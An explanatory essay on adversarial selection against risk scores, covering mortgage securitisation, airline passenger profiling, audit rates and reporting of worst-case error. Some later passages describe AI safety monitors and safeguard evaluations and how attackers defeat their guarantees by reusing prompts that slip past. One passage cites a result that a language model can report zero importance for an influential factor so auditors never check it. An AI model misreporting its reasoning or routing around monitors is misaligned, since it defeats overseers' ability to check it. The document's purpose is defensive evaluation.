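Securitization also made it cheaper for lenders to raise money, which could have made riskier borrowers profitable without any loss of screening. But interest rates became more alike among people with the same credit score. They should have spread out if lenders knew which borrowers were riskier, because lenders would have charged those borrowers more.

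Borrowers might also have temporarily inflated their credit scores to get loans. Rajan and colleagues looked for scores that dropped soon after the loan and found more of them among borrowers with high scores. The model's errors were largest at low scores, so temporary inflation does not explain the pattern well.

Another possibility is that lenders made visibly riskier loans. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (2017) suggests that such loans, rather than securitization itself, may have been the main problem, though it also notes that low-documentation mortgages did especially badly. Visible risk explains a rise in defaults more easily than a failure to predict them, because the model already included credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The model could still have missed other visible features or handled unusual combinations of features badly. Studies that directly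 compare sold loans with loans that lenders kept have also given mixed results.

False reporting is harder to rule out. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* compares what investors were told about loans with the loans' actual characteristics. Misreported loans had delinquency rates more than 60% higher than otherwise similar loans, and intermediaries became more likely to sell misreported loans as the housing market boomed. At least some of the false reporting probably came from within the financial industry rather than from borrowers.

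Misreporting loan data would manipulate the features rather than select on hidden information, but it would cause much the same errors. If a lender reports a loan-to-value ratio of 80% when the true figure is 95%, the model will predict too few defaults even if it is exactly right about the effect of the ratio. False claims about income would be easiest to make on low-documentation loans, where the model did worst.

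Investigators could separate false reporting from lost screening by refitting the model with each loan's true characteristics, taken from property and credit records. If the errors disappeared, false reporting would explain them, and if they remained, lost screening would be more likely. Lenders' files could then show whether loan officers had stopped checking appraisals and jobs. Data on how many loans each lender sold would also help. Rajan and colleagues had only market-wide figures, so they could not compare lenders that increased their sales at different times.

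### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as an instance of the Lucas critique. In a 1976 paper, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. A default model fitted while lenders kept most of their loans describes the borrowers those lenders chose to accept. There is no reason to expect it to hold for the borrowers they accept when someone else will bear the losses.

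Fitting the model to a longer history could make its predictions worse by mixing loans from before and after the change. A forecaster would need to notice that lenders' incentives had changed, then use more cautious estimates until enough new loans had been repaid or defaulted. The same problem affects bank regulation, because the international Basel II rules let banks use default models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank whose model predicts too few defaults will hold too little capital.

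Credit rating agencies do not seem to have made this adjustment in time. The safest part of a loan pool, rated AAA, is protected by a cushion of other investors' money that absorbs the first losses. If the agencies had foreseen where models would fail, they would have required a larger cushion for pools with larger prediction errors. For loans from 2005 and 2006, Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the size of the cushion and the size of the errors. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. By then, the market for top-rated subprime securities had been falling for four months.

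## Whether deterrence and random checks limit the damage

The Medicare and mortgage scores failed because firms could choose whom to send and gained by choosing people the scores misjudged. An organisation may be able to limit that freedom without improving the score, by making bad cases riskier to send. People have argued about this most over airline security. In 1999 the US aviation regulator introduced a computer system that scored passengers for risk and selected some for a closer search. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that a terrorist group can send members on harmless trial flights to learn which of them get low scores, then use one of those members for the attack. They concluded that this makes profiling no better than random searches.

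### Learning a score before an attack

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, built a simple model of the dispute with six parameters:

- C is the chance that the system rates an actual terrorist as high-risk.
- r is the share of low-risk passengers whom staff pick at random for the thorough search.
- p₁ is the chance that basic screening, which everyone goes through, stops the attacker.
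- p₂ is the chance that basic screening and the thorough search together stop the attacker.
- n is the number of people in the plot who could carry out the attack.
- T is the lowest chance of success at which the group will go ahead.

An attacker gets only basic screening with probability (1 − C)(1 − r) and the thorough search otherwise, so the chance of success is

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂).

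In the main example, C is 60%, p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 85%, r is zero, and T is 25% for a lone attacker. If the attacker doesn't know their score, they have a 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15% = 41% chance of success. This is above T, so they attack.

Now suppose the attacker takes a trial flight first. There is a 60% chance that staff search the attacker thoroughly, in which case the attacker learns that a real attempt would succeed only 15% of the time and gives up. There is a 40% chance that the attacker learns their score is low and then attacks, with an 80% chance of success. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 80% = 32%. Probing lowers this chance because it discourages an attacker who would otherwise have gone ahead and sometimes succeeded.

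This result depends heavily on T. If T is below 15%, the attacker attacks whatever they learn, and the chance stays at 41%. If T is between 41% and 80%, the attacker would not attack without a trial flight but does so after learning that their score is low, so probing raises the chance from zero to 32%. Elsewhere in the paper, Martonosi and Barnett treat T as equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%. The average chance in this example is then about 13% without probing and 32% with it, so probing would help attackers on balance.

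The group's chance of success after probing also depends on its number of members, n. If the system scores each member independently, a group of two has a 64% chance of including someone with a low score and a 51% chance of success. With five members, the chance of success rises to 74%. If the members are so alike that the system flags all of them or none, the chance of success is 32% regardless of the group's size.

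### What each side assumed

Critics of profiling assumed that a group has an unlimited supply of members with independent scores, that a member's score stays the same between a trial flight and the attack, and that the odds a low-scored member faces are good enough for the group to attack. Martonosi and Barnett doubt the first two assumptions and think the critics gave too little weight to deterrence.

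Supporters assumed that C is close to 100% and that the thorough search nearly always works. One study had estimated C at 90% to 96%, but the system flagged only six of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. In undercover tests in 2003, screeners at 15 airports repeatedly missed weapons and explosives. If the thorough search finds no more than basic screening does, it makes no difference whom the system selects. *CAPPS II* (Barnett, 2004), an earlier paper on a planned replacement for the system, had suggested making the replacement one component of security instead of the foundation.

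### Better basic screening for every passenger

When random searches are rare, the chance of stopping an attacker who tries is approximately

p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁).

Martonosi and Barnett guess that profiling flags an attacker 50% of the time (C), that basic screening catches 20% of the attackers it checks (p₁), and that a thorough search catches 50% (p₂). Together these give a 35% chance of catching an attacker. If better basic screening raises p₁ by five percentage points and improves the thorough search equally, that chance rises to 40%. C would have to rise by about 17 points to produce the same gain, because better profiling helps only with newly flagged attackers, and only by the difference between p₂ and p₁. Even if p₂ stayed at 50%, raising p₁ by five points would add 2.5 points to the total, while raising C by five would add 1.5.

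The advantage is larger against a group that has already found a low-scored member, because a more accurate profile doesn't stop someone it still scores as low-risk. In an example by Chakrabarti and Strauss, staff search 8% of passengers at random and catch 29% of terrorists. Raising the detection rate of basic screening from 25% to 40% increases the share caught to 43%, with no extra searches.

Deterrence can multiply these gains. If T is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, 80% of groups attempt an attack when the chance of success is 65%, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.8 × 65% = 52%. Cutting the chance of success by five points, to 60%, also reduces the share of groups that try to 70%, so the overall chance falls by ten points, to 42%. Martonosi and Barnett stress that nobody knows the true parameters. They also do not compare costs, and better equipment for every passenger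 could cost far more than a better profile.

### Random checks on low-scored cases

The parameter r represents a random check, in which an organisation fully investigates a random sample of the cases that the score would pass. These checks cover low-scoring cases, unlike Stripe's random release of blocked payments.

Every low-scored case needs some chance of a check, because an organisation that checks only high-scored cases gives people a reason to seek low scores. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) proves a related result about language models that report how much each factor influenced a decision. If an auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model can do better by reporting zero for a factor that had some influence, because the auditor will then never check it.

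Senders also must not learn the result of the draw in advance. In 2012, experts warned that passengers could read in their boarding-pass bar code whether they would get a full or a limited check. A terrorist group could then have sent only members assigned a limited check, whatever the official rate of random searches. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, a letter written in response, proposes making the draw at the checkpoint, with a pair of dice if necessary.

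High-scored cases should still get more checks, but perhaps not in proportion to their risk. Schneier (2010), in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, quotes a study which found that searching people in proportion to their risk is no more efficient than searching at random, because staff keep searching the same innocent high-risk people. Suppose there is one terrorist among 10,000 travellers, with a 50% chance of belonging to a high-risk group of 100. If staff keep no record of whom they have cleared, either method takes 10,000 searches on average to find the terrorist. The best policy is to search people in proportion to the square root of their risk. Each person in the group is 99 times as likely as anyone else to be the terrorist, so staff should search them about ten times as often, which reduces the average to about 6,000 searches. The calculation assumes that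 the risk estimates are right and that the terrorist does not react to them.

### The check rate that removes the profit

For most fraud, the organisation can add a penalty to the risk of failure. Suppose a false claim earns 100 if it passes, and a check that exposes it costs the sender that 100 plus a penalty of 2,000. If the organisation checks a share q of low-scored claims, the expected profit from a false one is

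100(1 − q) − 2,000q = 100 − 2,100q,

which is zero when q = 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. In general, the required check rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

This formula does not include the score, so the condition is the same for someone who manipulates features and someone who relies on hidden information, as long as the check establishes the truth about the case. If a thief makes a payment look exactly like a legitimate one, the company can still detect the fraud by calling the cardholder.

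Real penalties vary widely. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) give the example of Virginia in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. A driver who evades a toll there must pay it plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the required check rate is again 4.8%. China fines companies five to ten times their turnover from unlicensed exports. If a company's gain equals that turnover and it loses only the fine, the required rate is between 10% and 20%.

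The check rate needed to deter lying is lower for people who have a good honest alternative. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who values approval at 1 and getting caught at −1. Earning a credential that leads to approval reduces the payoff by 0.6, leaving 0.4. Lying about assets reduces it by 0.2 plus 2 times the check rate. At a check rate of 5%, lying leaves 0.7, so the applicant lies. At 40%, it leaves 0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%, where both options leave 0.4. If the applicant had no honest way to get approved, lying would be worthwhile until the check rate reached 40%.

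### Auditing applicants with a limited budget

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2021) studies an agency that scores people partly on what they report about themselves and can check only a fixed number of reports. Without checks, the agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring everything people report.

When everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, the agency's best policy is to skip reports that must be true, check any that must be false, and check all other successful applicants at the same rate. Any lie that gets someone over the threshold brings the same benefit, so if the agency checked some kinds of claim less often, people would make those claims. With 1,000 such applicants and a penalty of 20 times the benefit, 48 checks are enough to remove the expected gain from lying. With 30 checks, lying still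 yields 1 − 21 × 0.03 = 37% of the benefit on average.

The problem is harder when only a fixed number of people can get the benefit, such as a place in public housing. Applicants cannot be sure what score they need, and the agency gives the place of anyone caught lying to the next person. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard. Checking all the winners at the same rate can leave a larger incentive to lie than the best policy would, but they prove a limit on the difference. With 30 checks for 1,000 places and the same penalty, the difference is at most 37% of the benefit.

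These results concern one person who considers lying while everyone else is honest. If many people lie at once, a fixed number of checks can be too few to deter them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people qualify for a benefit of 100, the penalty for a false claim is 2,000, and the agency can check 100 claims. If only qualified people claim, the check rate is 10% and a false claim loses 110 on average. If all 10,000 claim, the rate is 1% and a false claim gains 79 on average. Both situations are stable, because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

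Das and colleagues therefore judge each policy by its worst stable outcome. In this example, with 476 checks or fewer (4.8% of 10,000), universal false claiming is stable under every policy available to the agency. With more checks, the agency can prevent it by committing to put all its checks on claims for the benefit whenever more people claim than qualify. To do this, the agency has to know how many people qualify, and a payment company does not know nearly as precisely how many honest payments to expect in a band. The company can avoid the problem by fixing the share of payments it checks instead of the number, but its workload will then grow during an attack.

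Das and colleagues prove that if the total loss from getting caught doubles, the agency can halve its check rate without changing anyone's behaviour. But people differ in how much they have to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform check rate deters those with the most to lose first, and that an organisation weighing the cost of checks will often do best to tolerate the rest. The bad cases that still arrive in a low score band will then come from people who lose little if caught, and the calculation does not limit how many cases each of them sends.

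### Random checks as measurement

Checks also measure the band error rate, even if they deter nobody. If the true rate is e, the chance that n random checks find no bad cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on its rate. If 3,000 random checks of low-scored cases find nothing bad, the organisation can be 95% confident that the band error rate is below about 0.1%.

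A band's true fraud rate has to be far below 0.1% for the band to pass this test reliably. At a true rate of 0.02%, the chance of 3,000 clean checks is 55%. To show that a band's rate is no higher than the 0.015% average for European card payments, a company would need 20,000 checks with no fraud.

The bound applies only to the mix of cases that was arriving when the organisation made the checks. Suppose a company checks 3,000 of the 100,000 payments in a low band one month and finds no fraud. The next month, a gang adds 3,000 fraudulent payments, and the band's error rate rises to 2.9%, even though the first month's bound was correct. If the company keeps checking 3% of the band, it will find about 90 of the new frauds, perhaps within days, while disputes could take two months to arrive. Continued checks remove much of the delay that weakens monitoring, but they don't prevent losses before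 they find the first fraud.

The bound is too loose to be useful for rare disasters. Chakrabarti and Strauss put the number of US air passengers at more than 639 million a year. After 3,000 searches that find no weapons, just under one passenger in 1,000 could still be armed, or over 600,000 a year. Airports learn more by sending their own testers through with weapons, as in the 2003 tests, although these tests measure how often screening fails, not how many attackers come.

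### Checks that miss what they look for

The calculations so far assume that a check always detects a bad case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If checks detect only a share d of bad cases, the bound from 3,000 clean checks rises from 0.1% to 0.1%/d. That is 0.2% if checks detect half of them and 0.5% if they detect a fifth.

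Deterrence weakens in the same proportion. In the example, removing the profit requires checking 4.8% of claims if checks expose every false claim they examine, 9.5% if they expose half, and 24% if they expose a fifth. If they expose fewer than 4.8%, even checking every claim would leave a profit.

Adversaries can also choose the kind of case that checks are worst at detecting. Martonosi and Barnett quote a congressman's remark that a metal detector will never find plastic explosives. An average detection rate measured on guns and knives would not apply to an attacker who carries explosives. A company that checks payments by sending a code to the customer's phone will approve a thief who has taken over that phone.

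### Actors who cannot be punished

With no penalty, the required check rate is 100%, because a sender who is caught only misses out on the gain and so has no reason to stop trying. A small penalty barely lowers that rate. If an AI company bans a user who seeks dangerous instructions, and a new account costs the user 5, a request worth 100 to them remains worthwhile until the company checks 95% of such requests. Card thieves who use stolen identities also lose little when caught. The law also limits how much an organisation can penalise the people it does identify.

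Only the risk of failure can deter a terrorist who expects to die. In Martonosi and Barnett's main example, an attacker who knows that their score is low succeeds with probability 80% − 65% × r, where r is the share of low-risk passengers searched at random. To deter a group that requires at least a 25% chance of success (T = 25%), staff would have to search about 85% of low-risk passengers. If T were 75%, searching 8% would be enough. Random searches alone therefore deter only groups that require a high chance of success.

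Penalties for misreporting are more promising against firms, which have contracts, assets and future income to lose. But they don't deter selection among accurately reported cases, which caused much of the damage in Medicare. If a plan enrols a cancer patient in remission, an audit of the medical record will confirm the diagnosis, and the government will still pay too much. With misreported mortgages, by contrast, an independent appraisal could have exposed a false loan-to-value ratio. To discourage selection among accurate cases, an organisation has to make senders bear some of the cost of bad outcomes, for example by making lenders keep a larger share of their loans.

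### Costs to innocent people

In a low-risk band that works well, nearly everyone checked is innocent. If a check costs $5, checking 4.8% of payments adds an average of about 24 cents per payment, an eighth of the $1.92 the merchant earns on an average sale in the 2% band. Searching 2% of US air passengers at random would mean almost 13 million searches a year.

Checks can also wrongly accuse people. Suppose a company checks 476 of 10,000 honest claims, and 1% of those checks mistakenly find fraud. About five honest people then lose their 100 and pay the 2,000 penalty. Doubling the check rate would wrongly accuse about five more, and it would prevent no more fraud if the original 4.8% rate already deters everyone who can lie. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, in a simple version of their model where checks sometimes accuse honest applicants, accuracy is highest at the lowest check rate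 that deters lying.

A firm and a regulator would choose different ways to reach the same level of deterrence. Checks cost the firm money, while the people it wrongly accuses bear most of the harm from penalties, so the firm prefers the highest penalty allowed and few checks. A regulator that counts this harm prefers lower penalties and more checks.

This comparison covers only deterrence, but fewer checks also make the band error rate harder to measure. With a penalty of 20,000 instead of 2,000, the company could deter false claims by checking 0.5% of cases, or 50 out of 10,000 claims. If all 50 were clean, it could be 95% confident only that the band error rate was below about 6%, compared with about 0.6% after 476 clean checks.

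## How to report worst-case conditional error rates

Random checks measure the error rate among the cases an organisation receives now. A merchant deciding whether to rely on a score next month also needs to know how high that rate could go if someone started choosing which cases arrive. The worst-case conditional error rate is the highest band error rate or miss rate that any actor within stated limits could cause.

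Without limits on the adversary, the worst band error rate is 100%, like the worst miss rate, because added frauds can far outnumber the honest payments. A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety checks for AI agents, considers attackers who can give bad cases every score that good cases receive. A rule based on the score can then avoid all misses only by blocking every good case.

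Limits on the attacker make a useful bound possible. Suppose developers choose a threshold on ordinary data so that an agent does something unsafe in at most a share δ of its tasks. Each task has H steps, and the attacker can raise the risk of a miss by at most η at each step. The paper's bound is then

share of tasks with an unsafe action ≤ δ + Hη,

up to a maximum of 100%. With δ = 2% and 20 steps, an attacker who adds one percentage point per step raises the bound to 22%, and one who adds five points raises it to 100%. A developer who leaves out η and reports 2% has a guarantee only for the case where nobody attacks.

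### What an adversary model should contain

An adversary model for a risk score should state the actor's choices, knowledge of the scoring model, number of attempts and costs, as well as any hidden information, such as which cards are stolen.

A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, covers what attackers can do and what they know about the model. Their capabilities include altering the cases that a model scores, sending it queries and inserting examples into its training data. A company that retrains every week should include inserted training examples, because fraudsters supply some of the payments from which the model learns. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only use it as an ordinary customer would. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks a way to test the worst case.

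The report should state on a separate line whether the attacker can see scores. In tests on network intrusion detectors, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) found that direct access to the detector's score mattered more than the number of candidate attacks the adversary could try. A processor that shows scores to merchants should therefore assume that an intermediary sees them too.

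NIST's categories of knowledge concern only the model, so hidden information about cases needs a separate entry.

Attempts and cost depend on who the likely attackers are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for an AI assistant in which the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. With a description this specific, a company can hire testers who are at least as capable, and readers can see that the result does not cover a well-funded group of experts.

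### The band error rate at each adversarial share

When every adversarial case is bad, the band error rate follows from the score and the adversarial share of arrivals, by the mixture formula for the 10,000-payment example. An evaluator can publish the whole curve instead of guessing how many fraudsters will come:

| Adversarial share of the band | Error rate at a score of 0.1% | Error rate at a score of 2% |
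|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11.8% |

Each merchant can then look up its own limit. The merchant who breaks even at 3.8% starts to lose money in the 2% band when fraudsters supply about 1.9% of arrivals, or 192 frauds added to 10,000 ordinary payments. In a band of the same size with a score of 0.1%, that merchant starts to lose money at 390 added frauds.

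The evaluator should also report how many ordinary cases the band receives. The same 300 frauds are 2.9% of a band with 10,000 ordinary payments but only 0.03% of one with a million.

### The miss rate when attackers route bad cases

Suppose a detector misses 10% of bad cases in the natural distribution, but attackers have found a route, such as a particular kind of device, by which 95% of bad cases pass. If they send 40% of all bad cases that way, the miss rate is

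0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95% = 44%.

The miss rate under attack is (1 − r)m + rp, where m is the natural miss rate, r is the share of bad cases that attackers route, and p is the chance that a routed case passes. The formula is the same whether attackers redirect existing bad cases or add new ones.

It also helps a company decide what to fix. Halving the natural miss rate to 5% lowers the total only from 44% to 41%, while cutting the pass rate on the attackers' route from 95% to 50% lowers it from 44% to 26%.

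The evaluator must estimate p through adaptive testing and should report it with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score for this purpose because misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a benchmark designed to study it.

### The worst part of a score band

An intermediary who selects among existing payments can raise the average loss more by selecting a few than by selecting many. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, measure this with the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. To find it, an evaluator would sort cases by their true risk and average over the riskiest ones that make up that share. Investors use the same kind of average, called conditional value-at-risk, to describe losses in bad times.

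In the 10,000-payment example, the riskiest tenth of the band is the 1,000 payments with a risk of 15.5%, so the worst rate for a tenth is 15.5%. The riskiest fifth also includes 1,000 payments with a risk of 0.5%, which brings the average down to 8%. For any share u of at least a tenth, the worst rate is

0.5% + 1.5%/u.

It is 3.5% for half of the band and 2% for all of it.

True risks are unknown, so the estimate takes two stages. The evaluator first trains a model on part of the data to predict the error from chosen attributes, then averages the model's highest predictions on the rest of the data. Li, Namkoong and Xia then correct this average for the difference between predicted and actual losses in the group of cases with those predictions. For a band error rate, the corrected figure is essentially the share of cases in the group that turned out bad.

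The estimate is too low when the first model picks the wrong cases. If only 600 of the 1,000 payments it picks are the riskier kind, the 1,000 contain about 95 frauds, and the estimate is 9.5% instead of 15.5%.

The chosen attributes determine what kind of selection the figure covers. If they are delivery address and device, it covers selection by an intermediary who can see both. The most cautious choice includes the outcome itself, which assumes the actor knows which payments are fraudulent. All 200 frauds would then fall in the worst tenth of payments, giving it a fraud rate of 20%, and the worst fiftieth would be 100% fraud.

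An evaluator can set the share to that of the smallest group that matters. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. For payments, volume is a natural basis for the choice, because an intermediary who has to send at least 1,000 of the band's 10,000 payments can't select less than a tenth of them.

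If no share is an obvious choice, the evaluator can instead report the smallest share at which the worst rate is still acceptable. For the merchant, this is about 45%. Sales stay profitable on average for any larger selection, but a smaller one could cause a loss. The share would be much lower for a score calibrated within the band's main groups.

### Success over repeated attempts

A low pass rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

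1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a detector passes each attempt with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. To keep that chance below 10%, the detector would have to pass only about 0.5% of attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent. If a guard model always gives a request the same score, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it 20 times. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a rough guide and can't replace measured success rates.

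Clymer and colleagues propose measuring each tester's effort in hours and plotting it against the number of harmful requests that the AI assistant has fulfilled. The company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. Actual bans would waste testers' time and make the results erratic. For example, 20 attempts at six minutes each take two hours. If the company would have banned the tester after every fifth attempt and a new account takes three hours, the three extra accounts add nine hours, for a total of 11.

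They then combine these curves with estimates of how long people would be willing to keep trying. In their example, the company also buys working attacks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. Market prices are a useful check on the testers' results, since someone who can buy a cheap attack doesn't have to spend hours searching for one.

### What a guaranteed miss rate assumes

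Some methods choose a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. As an AI model produces output, the monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to estimate the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold.

To set the threshold, they collect n outputs known to be unsafe and use the lowest threshold for which

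(number missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target miss rate.

With 199 unsafe outputs and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. With fewer than 19 unsafe outputs, no threshold can meet the target. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of outputs that could have been collected. A stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence, but it needs more data and raises more false alarms.

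Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that future cases come from the same population as the collected ones. An attacker breaks this assumption by finding a prompt that leads to one of the nine missed outputs and using it repeatedly. With the routing in the earlier example, a guaranteed 5% would become 41%.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the guarantee on mathematical mistakes. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but when that level was low, the monitor raised many false alarms. Nobody in the test was trying to get mistakes past the monitor, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor is only as robust to attack as the model that supplies its scores.

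Guarantees on the band error rate have the same weakness. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests methods that accept cases below a threshold and are meant to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted cases stays within a limit. When random splits of simulated data put the same groups in the calibration and test sets, the error rate for a method based on an exact binomial bound exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When Zhou and Wang calibrated the method on three groups and tested it on three others, the rate exceeded the limit in 11% to 30% of trials.

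A few hard groups caused most of the failures. In a test on AI-generated images, the threshold was meant to keep the error rate below 20%. Fakes made up at most 2% of accepted images for some image generators, but 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM. Someone who wanted fakes accepted would only have to use one of those two. Setting the threshold for the hardest group in the calibration data prevented most failures in the simulation, but with an error limit of 10%, it cut the share of cases accepted from 62% to 2%.

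Zhou and Wang also tested a common shortcut, in which a developer picks a threshold because the observed error rate is within the limit. The true rate exceeded a 5% limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials, even though the population had not changed. They therefore recommend that evaluators report the type of bound, its confidence level, how they split the data, and how often the error rate exceeded the limit over repeated splits. An evaluator who expects attacks should also hold out whole kinds of attack, because a random split puts every kind in both halves.

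Other methods perform better under adversarial conditions, sometimes by abstaining. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods on questions arranged in 16 adversarial orders. A fixed threshold exceeded its risk limit in 14 orders, and a standard risk-control method did so in four. The paper's own method never exceeded its limit, but it acted on no questions in nine of the orders. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a fixed threshold with a 2% limit let through 3.6% to 6.5% under adaptive and unfamiliar attacks on AI agents. A method that calibrated separately for different fields in the agents' tool calls let through none of the tested attacks.

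### Choosing a threshold when the score may be wrong

A merchant who knows how wrong a score might be can adjust the threshold. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) look for the threshold with the smallest possible regret, the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

Suppose a merchant wants to reject payments with a true fraud rate above 2%, and the score in any band could be off by up to three percentage points. Payments scored at 2% could then have a fraud rate between 0% and 5%. If the merchant accepts them, the rate could be three points above the limit, but if it rejects them, the rate could be at most two points below, because it cannot fall below zero. At a score of 1%, the range is 0% to 4% and either decision could be wrong by two points, so a threshold of 1% minimizes the worst-case error.

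For a low break-even risk t and a largest error e in any band, their result is

- t, if e is at most t
- 2t − e, if e is between t and 2t
- 0, if e is more than 2t.

A limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) is much less useful, because nearly all of the error could be in the low score bands. With a 2% break-even risk and an ECE of up to three percentage points, the best threshold falls to the lowest score the model can give.

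The threshold formula needs adjusting for fraud, because added frauds can only raise the true rate. If the true rate can exceed the score by up to e but not fall below it, balancing the regrets as before gives a threshold of t − e/2. The merchant's break-even rate t is 3.8%, and the 300 added frauds raise the rate by e = 2.9 points, so the threshold should be about 2.4%. The original formula would leave it at 3.8%. To avoid losing money even in the worst case, the merchant would have to accept only scores below about 0.9%. Fraudsters will target whichever score band is accepted, so e must also hold at the new threshold.

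Rothblum and Yona tested cautious thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries. A model trained without data on patients' oxygen levels was badly calibrated for those who had had low oxygen. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than using no model, and a cautious threshold removed this harm. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming a large error gave up much of its benefit.

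### What current rules and guidance require

US bank regulators still rely mainly on past outcomes to assess models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitor its performance, and consider recalibrating it if it gets worse. It also replaces a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, where people obviously adapt to the model, but it does not discuss such adaptation. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring it.

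According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and to protect the systems against attacks, including inputs designed to fool a model. The article does not specify whether the declared accuracy must hold during an attack. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, urges providers to communicate performance without misleading statements. An unqualified claim of 2% for a score band that fraudsters can enter would fit poorly with that guidance.

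These duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, through which it could recommend worst-case rates.

British guidance on AI safeguards comes closest to recommending an adversary model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they considered and what they assume. It recommends that they then document their evidence, involve third parties and reassess the safeguards regularly. The principles are voluntary, and the institute's summary does not prescribe a particular error rate.

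### Objections to publishing worst-case rates

Worst-case rates depend heavily on the attacker's assumed budget, and companies may object that this makes them vacuous, because an evaluator can produce almost any number by changing the budget. But an ordinary calibration figure also depends on a budget, since it assumes that the adversarial share of cases will stay the same. Publishing a curve of worst-case rates across budgets lets readers apply their own assumption. If nobody can defend a particular budget, the evaluator can still report the one at which the merchant starts to lose money.

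Systems that all fail eventually can also differ greatly in the measured effort needed to break them. The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two AI models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to get past their safeguards for certain harmful requests.

Sometimes the worst-case rate is close to 100% at a realistic budget. The figure is still useful, because a company should then stop passing low-scored cases without another check.

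A stronger objection is that publication helps attackers. If one processor reports that 256 stolen cards a week would make its low band unprofitable and a rival reports 2,000, gangs will know which one to target. If a report names parcel lockers as the worst part of a band, intermediaries will know exactly what to send.

Evaluators can limit this by publishing rates and budgets while withholding the features of the worst group and any attack that still works. They can share the full version with merchants and auditors in confidence, and delay publication until the company has fixed the worst weaknesses. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the UK institute similarly keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation but publishes selected results. Complete secrecy would mostly hurt merchants, because a gang can estimate its own pass rate by trying a few dozen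 cards, while a merchant who sees only a calibrated 2% has no comparable way to learn how quickly that figure could change.

### A sample report for the 2% band

The sample below uses the earlier example, in which only the 2% band passes. Testers who imitate a gang get 75% of their payments into that band, so a gang with 400 cards a week would add the 300 frauds from that example. Including the gang's 100 failed attempts, there would be 900 attempted frauds, of which the model would miss 500.

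Each week the company also checks a random sample of 300 payments from the band. It expects to find about six frauds in an ordinary week and 15 during such an attack. It would find 12 or more in about 2% of ordinary weeks and about 80% of weeks with an attack, so it treats a count of 12 or more as a sign that the reported calibration no longer holds.

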